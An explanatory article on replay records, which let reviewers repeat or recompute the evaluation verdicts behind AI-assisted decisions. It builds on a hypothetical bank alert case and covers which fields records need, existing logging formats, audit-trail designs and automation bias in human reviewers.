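# Replay records: showing which evaluation an AI output passed, and using them to account for AI-assisted decisions

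## What a replay record is and what it is meant to show

A replay record is a stored account of an evaluation, complete enough for another party to repeat or recompute its verdict. The evaluation may have tested a single AI output, such as a summary or a recommendation, or the system that produced it. Such records are needed because someone may question a decision months after it was made, when the model, its instructions and the software around it have changed and nobody remembers the case. Engineers have to build the record, the decision-maker has to rely on it, and an auditor or a court may have to judge it.

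In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a bank was reviewing transaction alerts, the flags that monitoring software raises on suspicious payments, on 4 March 2026. For one alert, an AI system had written a case summary ending with the recommendation "dismiss". A grader (the program, model or person that scores an output, here an automatic one) had checked how far the bank's own records supported the summary and scored it 0.91. The bank's pass rule, the condition it had fixed beforehand for turning a score into pass or fail, set the threshold at 0.85. The bank had also earlier tested the system on 500 past alerts that experts had labelled, and it agreed with the experts on 480. The analyst closed the alert. In November 2026, a reviewer asked, "Why did you trust this output?"

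### Two meanings of "it passed the evaluation"

The analyst will probably answer that the output passed the evaluation. That could refer to either of two things the bank did, and they support different conclusions.

The score of 0.91 comes from an *output check*, an evaluation of one particular output before anyone uses it. It is evidence only that, by this grader's measure, the records available to the grader supported the March summary well enough to meet the bank's threshold. It does not show that dismissing the alert was right, because a summary can be faithful to every record it draws on and still leave out the one payment that should have worried the analyst. Nor does 0.91 mean a 91 percent chance that the summary is correct, unless the bank has shown separately that the scores behave like probabilities. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that people read status words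 too broadly, taking "accepted" to mean "true" and "released" to mean "cleared for any use". People can misread "passed" in the same way.

The figure of 480 out of 500 comes from a *system evaluation*, a test of how the whole AI system tends to perform on many cases, usually run before deployment. An agreement rate of 96 percent gives reason to expect similar agreement on alerts that resemble the 500, though how strong a reason depends on what those alerts were like. It gives no direct evidence about the alert of 4 March. The system and the experts disagreed on 20 alerts, and a reviewer cannot tell from the total alone whether the March alert is more like those 20 or the other 480.

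To repeat the output check, a reviewer needs the summary exactly as the grader received it, the bank records behind it, the same version of the grader with the same instructions, and the pass rule in force that day. To recompute the 480, the reviewer needs the 500 alerts, the experts' labels, the system's answer on each alert, and the rule for counting an agreement. Keeping only the total is an easy mistake. *Regimes* (2026), a paper on a loop that improves an AI system and tests each change on held-out questions, reports that two early runs saved the overall change in score but not the results for individual questions. Replaying the runs' event logs could not recover those results, because the software had never logged the evaluation's outputs.

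The system evaluation also has to be linked to the system in use on the day in question. The *evaluated object* is the exact combination of model, prompt, tools and settings that an evaluation tested. If the bank had rewritten the prompt in February, the 480 would describe a system that no longer existed on 4 March. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) holds that a claim of the form "our evaluation shows that the agent does X" can be checked only if it names the evaluated object and the tool version. According to the paper, even then the evidence does not establish that the result carries over to a new deployment or data source.

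*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to running and testing such models, divides the production of an evaluation result into four stages. Identity covers the model, prompt and data; execution covers how the model ran; scoring turns outputs into results; and claim review determines what the results may be compared with and how broadly they apply. A fault at any stage can change the reported number even if the model stays the same. A record that says only "0.91, pass" covers just the scoring stage, so the other three remain open to dispute.

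### What it means to repeat a verdict

"Replay" covers three operations. *Re-scoring* applies the grader again to the stored output. *Playback* runs the process again with recorded model and tool responses instead of live ones. A *rerun* generates a new output with the same model and settings and compares it with the stored one. Re-scoring matters most for the bank's output check because the reviewer wants to know about the summary the analyst had, not another one the system might have written.

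According to *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a complete run record lets others audit a result and rerun it under the intended conditions, but the execution may still vary; anyone who needs byte-identical output should also keep a replay bundle. *Regimes* offers byte-identical replay only in an environment that contains the saved model responses, which its published files omit. Outsiders can recompute every reported statistic from the published results for each question, but they would have to ask for the saved responses to regenerate those results by replay.

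### Logs, model cards and explanations

A bank may already keep plenty of documentation that resembles a replay record but does not show how a particular decision was made. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kostakis Bouzoukas describes a hypothetical firm that uses AI to rank customer complaints. A reviewer asks why one complaint received low priority. The firm can hand over an ethics statement and a governance chart, but it has no timestamped record linking the input, the system's output, any human review and the final routing.

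An ordinary log comes closer to a replay record. It is a running list of events, and for AI systems it is usually written by the *harness*, the software that runs a model or agent and calls its tools. A log may contain everything a replay needs and still be of little use for one. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), which presents a harness for AI agents that develop trading strategies, tested this with 44 run records covering 30 tasks. A language model acting as auditor was given three views of each record. When the files were arranged by stage of work and linked to one another, the auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. The auditor found 43.2 percent of the evidence when the same files were unarranged and 27.6 percent when it had only the final files, and the researchers could not replay any decisions from either view. The researchers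 were testing their own format, and the auditor had a fixed number of lookups, so a more patient reader might have pieced together more from the unarranged files. But a reviewer also has limited time, and an ordinary log tends to lack links between files.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the log. A reader therefore has nothing to compare the log with unless there is a *second writer*, a party or component outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events.

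A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model, its uses and its test results. It covers the model in general, usually at release, so it cannot show what happened to a particular summary on a particular day. It can also be wrong about the system it describes, without any intent to mislead. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports errors of this kind in its own description of a defence against prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model reads. A review of the output for each request revealed them. The rule engine tested alone was a different module from the one inside the larger configurations, and the configuration names, documentation and summary statistics had given no hint of this. The published rule for blocking a request was not the rule in force. One component carried information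 over from earlier requests, so the results depended on the order of the test cases.

A replay record also differs from a model's explanation of its reasoning. Suppose the reviewer asks the model in November why it recommended "dismiss" in March. Its answer, however fluent, will be a new output and not evidence of what produced the original recommendation. Reasoning text that the bank saved in March dates from the time of the recommendation, but it is still the model's own account. Dai and colleagues class an agent's own words as "narration" and do not count them as corroboration. Timing matters for people's accounts too. A record that someone writes after the event may be accurate, but as Brandes notes, a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation.

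Brandes also discusses the distinction between explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. A replay record mostly helps with justification. It lets the analyst point to a check that the summary passed, under a rule the bank had set beforehand, but it does not explain why the model wrote "dismiss".

### Where the idea comes from

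Even before language models, people wanted to be able to check automated decisions after they were made. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) discusses visa lotteries, tax audits and credit decisions. It argues that authorities should be able to prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that they applied an announced set of rules consistently in each case. Publishing the source code would not prove this, because a person still could not tell whether the published rule had decided their own case.

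Their answer uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A computer can calculate a short string from any file without revealing the file's contents. The owner can later use a key to prove which file the string came from, and cannot pass off another file as the original. An agency would publish a commitment to its decision software before the first case arrives, then commitments to the inputs and outcome of each case as it decides them. If someone challenges an outcome, a court can order the agency to open the envelopes, then check that the software produces that outcome from those inputs.

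That check only works if the software gives the same result twice. The US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year, apparently did not meet this condition, because its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could repeat a draw. Kroll and colleagues proposed calculating every random choice from one small recorded number, called the seed. Anyone with the seed, the software and the applications could then repeat the draw, so together these amount to a replay record, although the proposal did not call them that.

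Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves some problems unsolved. An agency can still seal nonsense in the envelope or destroy the key, though its failure to open the envelope would be visible. Procedural regularity also does not make a rule good. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) replies that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes, and that technical constraints on the decision process cannot guarantee the absence of bias. The problem most relevant to the bank is machine learning, where a system infers its decision rule from data and no designer fixes the rule directly. Kroll and colleagues accept that nobody can verify such a rule in the way they describe. A language model is an extreme case. The bank can commit to the exact model it used and still have no announced rule for when a summary should end in "dismiss", but it can announce the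 check, with its grader and its 0.85.

A second line of work began with robots. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and internal status so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lists the questions the proposal left open: which data to record, how often, over what period, and how to protect privacy.

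*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses a fictional case to show the value and limits of such a recorder. An elderly woman falls at home and her care robot raises no alarm. The recorder's data show that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its sensors were producing faulty readings. Investigators learn from an interview that a cleaner probably caused the faulty readings by wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the housing complex required. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident staged with volunteers, in which investigators again weighed the recorder's data alongside witness testimony.

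*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard that helps show why the design does not carry over to the bank. Once its storage is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest entries, which is reasonable when investigators arrive soon after an accident but useless when a reviewer arrives eight months after a decision. Each entry has a non-cryptographic checksum, which can catch accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate changes. The field for the robot's decision and its reason is optional. The standard covers what a machine sensed and did. Whether the machine's output had passed any test is outside its scope, and it has no dedicated field for an evaluation.

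Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) come closest to the bank's problem in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. They found a gap between two existing practices. Model cards and similar documents are snapshots, often compiled by hand for a release. Experiment trackers, which engineers use to follow training runs, store code versions, data and scores in detail but often omit who approved a change and why. Their audit trail joins the two by recording both technical events and the human decisions about them. They set five requirements for it: it should cover the whole life of the system, including handovers between organisations; keep events in time order; resist alteration and reveal any later tampering; let auditors run structured queries; and treat approvals, waivers and formal attestations as entries in their own right, with reasons and scope.

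The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to the training, deployment and serving software send an event whenever something relevant happens, while staff enter approvals and waivers through a separate tool. The storage layer appends each event to a *hash chain*. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data change. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the previous entry, so later edits can be detected. In the third layer, an auditor recomputes the chain and filters the events by model, dataset or deployment to rebuild a timeline.

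One of Ojewale and colleagues' two scenarios is also set in a retail bank. A customer follows an AI assistant's guidance on mortgages, and the bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable. With an audit trail, the bank can establish which model version, prompt template and settings were in use, and who had approved the rollout. It would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why this customer received this advice. Ojewale and colleagues say that, in general, a trail establishes the sequence of events but not their causes.

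Replay is also limited because their demonstration software stores only a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview. This is partly to keep sensitive text out of the trail. A hash could confirm that a summary someone presents in November is the one from March, but if the summary were lost, nobody could recover it or re-score it from those entries alone. Their design allows pointers to fuller logs under stricter access, and a bank that wants to repeat its output checks would have to keep such logs.

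### The three questions a challenge raises

A replay record may be false or incomplete. The grader may never have returned 0.91 for the text that the analyst saw, or the bank may have run the check several times and kept the best score. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic decision records, each with a single planted defect, and ran an automatic format check on them. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. A correctly formatted record with false contents would pass any such check. As Zhao and colleagues stress, tamper-proofing protects existing entries but does not reveal events that nobody recorded. Their remedy starts with an *auditable claim*, one whose policy, scope, decision rule, required records, and the writers of those records are all fixed before anyone checks it. "We check our summaries" is not auditable, but "Every summary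 that analysts received in March had first scored at least 0.85 with this version of the grader" could be, once the bank also names the records that would settle it and who writes them.

A replay can show whether the verdict repeats, which is a narrower question than whether the score repeats. If a reviewer re-scores the stored summary and gets 0.88, the score has changed but the verdict is still a pass. If the reviewer gets 0.84, the verdict becomes a fail, and the bank has to account for an earlier pass that may have depended on chance variation in the grader.

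A replay record does not show whether the evaluation was any good. Kroll and colleagues likewise distinguished the consistent use of a rule from the merit of the rule. Suppose the bank's grader gave about 0.9 to nearly every summary, including those that omitted a suspicious payment. The record of 4 March could then be true and complete, and replaying it could give the same verdict every time, but the analyst would still have had little reason to trust the output.

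## What the record must contain

The designer of a replay record can test each possible field by asking what would happen in November without it. The reviewer might be unable to repeat the check. Or the reviewer might repeat it and get a different verdict for a reason unrelated to the March summary, or get the same verdict for a text the analyst never saw. The last two failures are worse because they may go unnoticed.

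### The evaluated object

The record must identify the model, the service or machine that ran it, the prompt, the tools, the settings and the harness. The model's name is often not enough. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI systems on two synthetic financial tasks. In one task, which resembles the bank's, the system investigates a transaction alert and answers "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate". The run records list one model as "granite3.3_latest". As Khatchadourian notes, local names of this kind do not fix the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who loads "latest" a year later may therefore get a different model. A dated version name is better, and for a model on the bank's own machines, a hash of the weights file is better still.

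The record must name the harness because it can determine how questions are presented to the model and how the answers are scored. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, under a harness called HELM and 48.8 under another called lm-eval-harness. The model is long obsolete, but harnesses can still cause such differences. If the record listed only the model and the test, a reader would assume that one of the two evaluators had made a mistake.

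Software can log a setting that it never used. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's choice of each word is, and people who want repeatable output usually set it to zero. In Khatchadourian's runs with Anthropic's models, the logs listed the temperature as zero, but the requests had left it out, so the models ran at the provider's default. Anyone who trusted the log and reran the agent at zero would have tested a different configuration and might have blamed the model for the difference. Khatchadourian recommends recording both the settings requested and the settings actually sent. The surest way to do that is to keep the raw request.

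### Inputs, retrieved documents and raw output

The bank's AI system wrote its summary from the alert and from records it looked up, such as the customer's profile and past payments. Those records change. If the reviewer grades the March summary against records looked up in November, a sentence that was accurate in March may appear unsupported, or an unsupported one may appear accurate. The replay record must therefore contain the text each lookup returned, not just the query.

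Khatchadourian's logs show how this evidence can be lost. When a case had produced different decisions in different runs, the software rewrote its log with empty lists where the tool outputs should have been. These cases most needed explaining, but nobody could use their records to check whether the evidence supported the answers. An empty list could also mean either that the tool found nothing or that the software saved nothing, so a record needs a different entry for each.

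The raw output matters because other software usually processes it before anyone sees a result. In the same study, a parser (a small program that extracts the decision from the model's text) searched for one of the allowed labels. If it found none, it entered the last label on the task's list, which for transaction alerts was "investigate". The saved records do not show which decisions came from the model and which from this default. "Investigate" is at least a cautious default, but a bank whose parser defaulted to "dismiss" would close alerts that the model had not recommended closing, and the stored label would be the same as if the model had chosen it. Storing the model's full text with the parser's label, and marking any default, would show which decisions came from the model.

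Batzner and colleagues found a similar loss when they reran three models on fourteen HELM tests and compared their results with the official ones item by item. On a reasoning test, the official records for Pythia-6.9B contained empty answers with scores of zero, but in the new run the same model gave real answers and earned some points. Lower-level files showed that the model had produced text in the official run, but every answer began with a line break, which the settings treated as the signal to stop, so the software cut each answer down to nothing before scoring it. The two runs had also used different serving software, one through a hosting company and the other on local machines. A reader who had only the scores and the trimmed answers would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

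### The grader, the test data and the pass rule

The record needs the grader's version, full prompt and settings, and the code that turns its reply into a number. The name of a score is a poor guide to what it measures. For example, the "faithfulness_score" field in Khatchadourian's run logs records whether the system's label matched the one written in the test case, though the name suggests the bank's measure of how far the sources support a summary.

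Even a standard measure can be computed in more than one way. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. To compute it, a program divides the model's total prediction error by the length of the text and raises *e* to the result. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B from one program and 8.79 from another, on the same text and with the same total error. The first program measured length in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, and the second measured it in words. A reviewer who tried to reproduce the 5.47 with the second program would get 8.79 and wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

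The record must also identify test data by more than a name and a count. HELM has a test in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the rerun by Batzner and colleagues each used 1,000 examples with the same 1,000 identification numbers, but the two sets had no examples in common. HELM builds a table of listings, draws a random sample with a fixed seed, and numbers the examples by position. A newer version of pandas, the library that builds the table, put the rows in a different order, so the same files, seed and instructions selected different pairs. Comparing results by number would have matched answers to unrelated questions. A hash of each example's text exposed the mismatch. The bank should keep its 500 alerts and a hash of each one's text. It should also give the experts' labels a version number, because experts sometimes change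 their minds.

The pass rule needs more than a single number, because it also has to cover results that fall between pass and fail. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* examined a defence that allows a request, blocks it or refers it to a person. The defence wrongly flagged 11.70 percent of harmless requests if referrals count as flags, and 1.51 percent if only blocks count. Both figures come from the same run, in which the defence referred 68.5 percent of all traffic to a person. Another version of the defence, with an extra review by a language model, turned 1,492 of those referrals into blocks. When referrals counted as flags, the two versions had the same numbers of correct and incorrect results, so the summary statistics did not show the change.

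The record should explain in words how the bank's 0.85 rule works, including whether a score of exactly 0.85 passes, whether 0.847 passes if the screen rounds it to 0.85, and what happens when the grader returns no score. It should also give the date the rule took effect and the threshold the software actually applied. In the audit of the prompt-injection defence, the researchers could work out the blocking threshold from the published results but not from the published configuration.

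### Scores, attempts and responsibility

The record should hold both the score and the verdict. The score shows whether the summary passed comfortably or barely. The verdict is needed because a later reader might otherwise apply the current threshold to the score by mistake.

Every attempt needs its own entry, including those that failed or returned nothing. Suppose an AI system's first summary scored 0.79 and its rewrite scored 0.91. A record of only the second score would be accurate but misleading, because readers need to know the number of attempts to judge how much weight to give a pass. Khatchadourian warns that a later success can obscure an earlier run unless the log keeps them apart. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a way to do this for AI systems that write software. Once a piece of code has a verdict, nobody changes the code or the verdict. If the code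 fails, the corrected version gets a new identity and is checked as a new item.

The record should also name whoever ran the evaluation. Batzner and colleagues distinguish between results from a model's developer, an independent party and the person submitting the record, because their incentives differ. In the bank, an automatic process ran the check, so the record should show which team controlled that process and whether the team that built the AI system could alter the grader.

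### The link to the output that the analyst used

Even a complete evaluation record helps the analyst only if it concerns the text the analyst receives. Between the check and the analyst's screen, software may shorten a summary, reformat it or generate it again after an error. To detect such changes, the bank can compute and store a hash of the summary when the grader receives it and another when the analyst does. Matching hashes show that the texts are identical. If the hashes differ, the bank needs both texts to find out why. Jarmak would also tie the verdict to the versions of the output and the grader, and to the identity of the environment.

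An experiment in *Reliable Before Profitable* shows what can happen without this link. When a reviewing model approves a trading strategy, the paper's harness freezes it as final. In 14 of 30 tasks, the researchers replaced the strategy between approval and freezing. An identity check caught all 14 replacements. When the researchers switched it off, no other safeguard caught any of them, and the harness froze all 14 based on approvals given to other strategies. Because the researchers staged the replacements, the result does not indicate how often this happens by accident.

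### What existing formats capture

Few organisations will want to design a format from nothing. *Every Eval Ever*, published in June 2026, offers a common format for evaluation results, along with a shared collection covering 22,235 models. A record has five blocks:

- the source of the result, including who ran the evaluation;
- the model and how the evaluator gained access to it;
- the settings for generating answers;
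- the results, with an explanation of how to read each measure;
- optionally, the individual test items with their prompts, outputs and scores.

The format accepts incomplete records because a strict one would exclude many existing results. Batzner and colleagues measured how incomplete the records are across 31 source formats, weighting each format equally. The model's name was always present, but the temperature appeared in only 23 percent of records and the platform that ran the model in 27 percent. When every record is weighted equally instead, the platform is missing or unknown in 98 percent. Most of the collection comes from published papers and leaderboards, so these figures reflect what people choose to publish. A bank that logs its own checks as they happen can keep much more complete records.

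The format records whether a high score is good or bad and what range the score can take, but its listed fields include no passing threshold and don't connect a test item to a decision that someone later made. A format for comparing models can reasonably omit both, but the bank would have to add them.

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), logs evaluations as it runs them, so it can capture more. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for these logs, lists the task and its version, the model and its settings, the versions of the installed software packages, and the scorers (Inspect's word for graders) with their arguments. It also lists the code's commit, which identifies a saved version of the code, and a flag that is set if the code had changed since that commit, in which case the commit doesn't identify exactly what ran. For each test item,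 the log holds the input, the target answer, the conversation, the output, the scores, any errors that led to a retry, and any switch to a fallback model. The log identifies the dataset by name, location and item numbers, without a hash of the contents, although it includes the text of each tested item.

According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect saves storage by default by keeping the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error, though a user can choose to keep them all. The log keeps the inputs and outputs either way. A mistake that affects every call, like the missing temperature, would show up in the first few raw calls, but one that began halfway through a run might not. The bank should turn on full logging for an output check, because any summary may later be disputed.

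Inspect also lets people edit a log after the run, for instance to correct a score after finding a fault in the grader. The function for editing scores keeps the original value and can record the editor's name and reason. But UK AISI's instructions show users how to load a log, change anything in it and overwrite the original, which bypasses the function that keeps the history. Retries are safer because Inspect writes a new file when a user resumes a failed run and leaves the old one in place.

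A format also needs a rule for missing results. The *Every Eval Ever* converter for lm-eval-harness files enters a score of zero and marks the answer as incorrect if it finds no numerical score, so missing data counts as a model failure. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) presents a protocol for recording individual decisions by AI systems. Its optional evaluation profile keeps a missing result from counting as a pass by recording separately whether the test ran and what it found. A test marked NOT_RUN can never become a PASS, and a result without evidence stays NOT_MEASURED. If the bank's grader had crashed on 4 March, entering either 0 or "pass" would have been wrong.

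The software fills in the profile and hashes the original result files, but a person must declare in a separate file how independent the evaluator was, what the evaluation covered and when it ran, because file names are not a reliable guide to these facts. The profile is experimental, and the software reads results from only one evaluation tool, Hugging Face's LightEval. The wider protocol also allows a decision record to name the policy behind a decision, such as the bank's pass rule, without including the policy's exact wording on that day. Abak cautions that recomputing the hashes does not re-evaluate the decision under that policy, so the bank should store the full text of its rule.

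### Whether fuller records help an auditor

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, put this to a small test. Brain API is a proposed control layer that chooses among several ways of meeting a request and saves a "decision artifact", a record of the options, the policies and the choice. Chernov compared it with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed change to a computer system at a time. He set six questions for an auditor to answer from the record alone:

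- Was the request admitted?
- Which option served it?
- What else did the system consider?
- Why did it reject each alternative?
- Was an acceptable alternative available?
- Can someone derive the decision again from the record?

The artifact contained answers to all six questions, while the log contained answers to only the first and fourth. The comparison favours the artifact because Chernov wrote the questions himself and an admission controller never receives any alternatives to record. For the last question, he checked whether the chosen option was the highest-ranked one marked acceptable in the artifact, and it was in all ten cases. This tests only whether the record is internally consistent, and it proves less than re-scoring would because it does not apply the policies again.

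Designers can learn more from what the artifact lacked. Chernov's definition requires it to hold seven things, but the prototype fully recorded only three: the options, the reason for the choice, and the reasons for rejecting the others. It partly recorded the request, the policy versions and the selected plan, and did not record the circumstances at the time. It still scored six out of six because none of the audit questions depended on the missing parts. Audit questions are a good way to find gaps in a record, but they reveal only the gaps that someone thought to ask about.

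A record with every field must also show which files belong together. In the audit test from *Reliable Before Profitable*, the model had to give the exact location and hash of each piece of evidence, and it found less than half when the files were unarranged, though none was missing. The researchers also needed to know which files belonged together to replay a decision, because they had to rerun the strategy's tests, combine the results with the reviewing model's saved proposal, and work out which strategy the harness should have frozen. The bank's verdict should therefore include the hashes of the summary, the grader prompt and the pass rule that produced it, so that a reviewer who starts from any one of them can find the rest.

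### The bank's record, filled in

The table gives a complete record for the alert of 4 March, with invented details. Long items, such as prompts and retrieved records, are stored in separate files, and the record holds their hashes. The last three columns show which items each kind of replay needs. Playback here covers the process from the alert to the verdict, including the grader's part. To grade the new summary from a rerun, the bank would also need the grader and the pass rule. For the system evaluation, the bank kept the final answers but not the intermediate responses, so it can re-score or rerun that evaluation but cannot play it back.

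Repeating the verdict does not require the unmarked rows, but the reviewer needs them to connect the verdict to this alert, to a responsible team and to the text that the analyst received. The record needs further fields to show what the analyst then saw and did.

| Field | Entry | Re-scoring | Playback | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output check** | | | | |
| Record, alert and time | Record 0187, alert 55213, 4 March 2026, 10:14 | – | – | – |
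| Model | Casewriter 2.1, version of 12 January 2026, on the bank's servers; hash of weights | – | – | yes |
| Prompt and tools | Prompt version 14, full text; definitions of three lookup tools | – | yes | yes |
| Settings sent | Temperature 0.2, limit of 800 tokens, copied from the raw requests | – | yes | yes |
| Harness | Code commit, no later changes; list of package versions | – | yes | yes |
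| Alert and retrieved records | Full text of the alert and of 23 bank records, with lookup times | yes | yes | yes |
| Raw model responses | Full text of all four responses, in order | – | yes | – |
| Summary as graded | Full text and hash; "dismiss" comes from the model's text, not from a default | yes | yes | yes |
| Grader | Support check version 3: model version, full prompt, settings, scoring code | yes | yes | – |
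| Grader's raw replies | Full text; none for the first call | – | yes | – |
| Pass rule | Pass if the unrounded score is at least 0.85; no score means "not run"; in force since 2 February 2026 | yes | yes | – |
| Score and verdict | 0.91, pass | yes | yes | – |
| All attempts | One summary; two grader calls, of which the first timed out without a score and the second returned 0.91 | – | yes | – |
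| Who ran the check | Automatic process under the model-risk team; the AI system's developers cannot change the grader | – | – | – |
| Summary as delivered | Hash identical to that of the summary as graded; reached the analyst's screen at 10:15 | – | – | – |
| **System evaluation** | | | | |
| Evaluated object and date | Same model, prompt, tools, settings and harness as above; 19 January 2026 | – | – | yes |
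| Who ran the evaluation | Model-risk team | – | – | – |
| Test data | 500 past alerts with supporting records; experts' labels, version 3; hash of each item | yes | – | yes |
| Answer for each alert | 500 recommendations with the full text of each summary | yes | – | yes |
| Counting rule | The system agrees with the experts if both give the same label; a missing answer counts as a disagreement | yes | – | – |
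| Result and attempts | 480 agreements out of 500; one complete run, no missing answers | yes | – | – |

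## Recording what the decision-maker saw and did

The 4 March record described so far ends at 10:15, when the summary reached the analyst's screen. It shows that the summary passed a check, but not whether the analyst knew that. The screen may have displayed the score, a green tick or nothing. The analyst may have taken a tick to mean that the recommendation was right, or closed the alert in four seconds without reading anything. Re-scoring would give 0.91 in each of these cases, so a reviewer could not learn from it why the analyst trusted the output. A pass gives someone a reason to rely on a summary only if they know about it and have a fair idea of what the grader tested.

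### How scores and labels change reliance

People often read more into a signal than it means. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels showing how confident a chatbot is in its answer. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of it that was correct. One assumed that a confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. In an experiment, 5,151 American adults each judged a screenshot of one answer. About 4,100 of them saw a confidence signal, and their average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 when the signal was high and 3.62 when it was low. This difference was small, but it was no smaller than the difference between right answers, which averaged 3.77, and wrong ones, which averaged 3.62.

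A high score can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI system displayed high certainty and 5.6 when it displayed low certainty (partial eta squared 0.12). An analyst's note may therefore sound firm partly because the screen showed a score of 0.91.

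*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received advice with errors that the researchers had planted in three cases. They scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 percent of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Because no group worked without AI, the difference could reflect harm from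 bad advice, the loss of good advice, or both.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of a display similar to the bank's. The trial gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average of three other language models' ratings. The bank's equivalents of the benchmark accuracy and the numerical rating would be the 480 out of 500 and the 0.91. The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the signals together, so it does not show which helped.

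Signals like these can mislead when the grader is wrong. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer questions about fictional company documents with the help of AI answers, some of which contained planted errors. Accuracy rose from 78 percent to 88 percent when coloured highlights marked suspect sentences by type of error. Written explanations added no measurable benefit, although participants ranked the display that included them as the most useful. In an exploratory test, the researchers reversed the labels on half the items. Accuracy was 79 percent on those items and 90 percent on the others. That test always came last, and the reversed and correctly labelled items used different questions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

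Trained bank analysts may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four had tested experts on tasks from their own work. But expertise does not reliably prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The bank therefore cannot assume either way whether its analysts check the summaries.

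### What to record about the decision

The record should preserve the screen as the analyst saw it, including the score, the threshold, any warnings, the stated limits of the check, and whether the analyst had to click to see them. Either an image or the screen layout's version and the values that filled it would do. The screen's omissions also matter. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, describes an "implied truth effect" from earlier research, in which people who see warnings on some items assume that the unmarked ones have passed a check. If the bank's screen warns only of failed checks, an analyst may think the output passed when the grader never ran.

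*Verified, not generated* (2026) studied a university course in which students relied on a label saying that an expert had verified AI-written study materials, instead of checking the materials themselves. The paper warns that such a label may stay in place after the checking has become cursory, and recommends recording who checked what, and when. Similarly, the word "passed" on the bank's screen should link to the grader version and pass rule in force that day.

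The order of events matters because people defer more to an AI suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports this effect even among physicians. Recording the first judgement also makes automation bias easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in pathology, describes a measure of how often a wrong machine output overturns a person's correct first judgement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, proposes that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Doing this for every alert would use up much of the time the summaries save, but the bank could do it for a random sample.

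The record should also show how much work each choice required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If dismissing an alert takes one click and escalating it requires a two-page form, the difference helps explain a high rate of dismissals.

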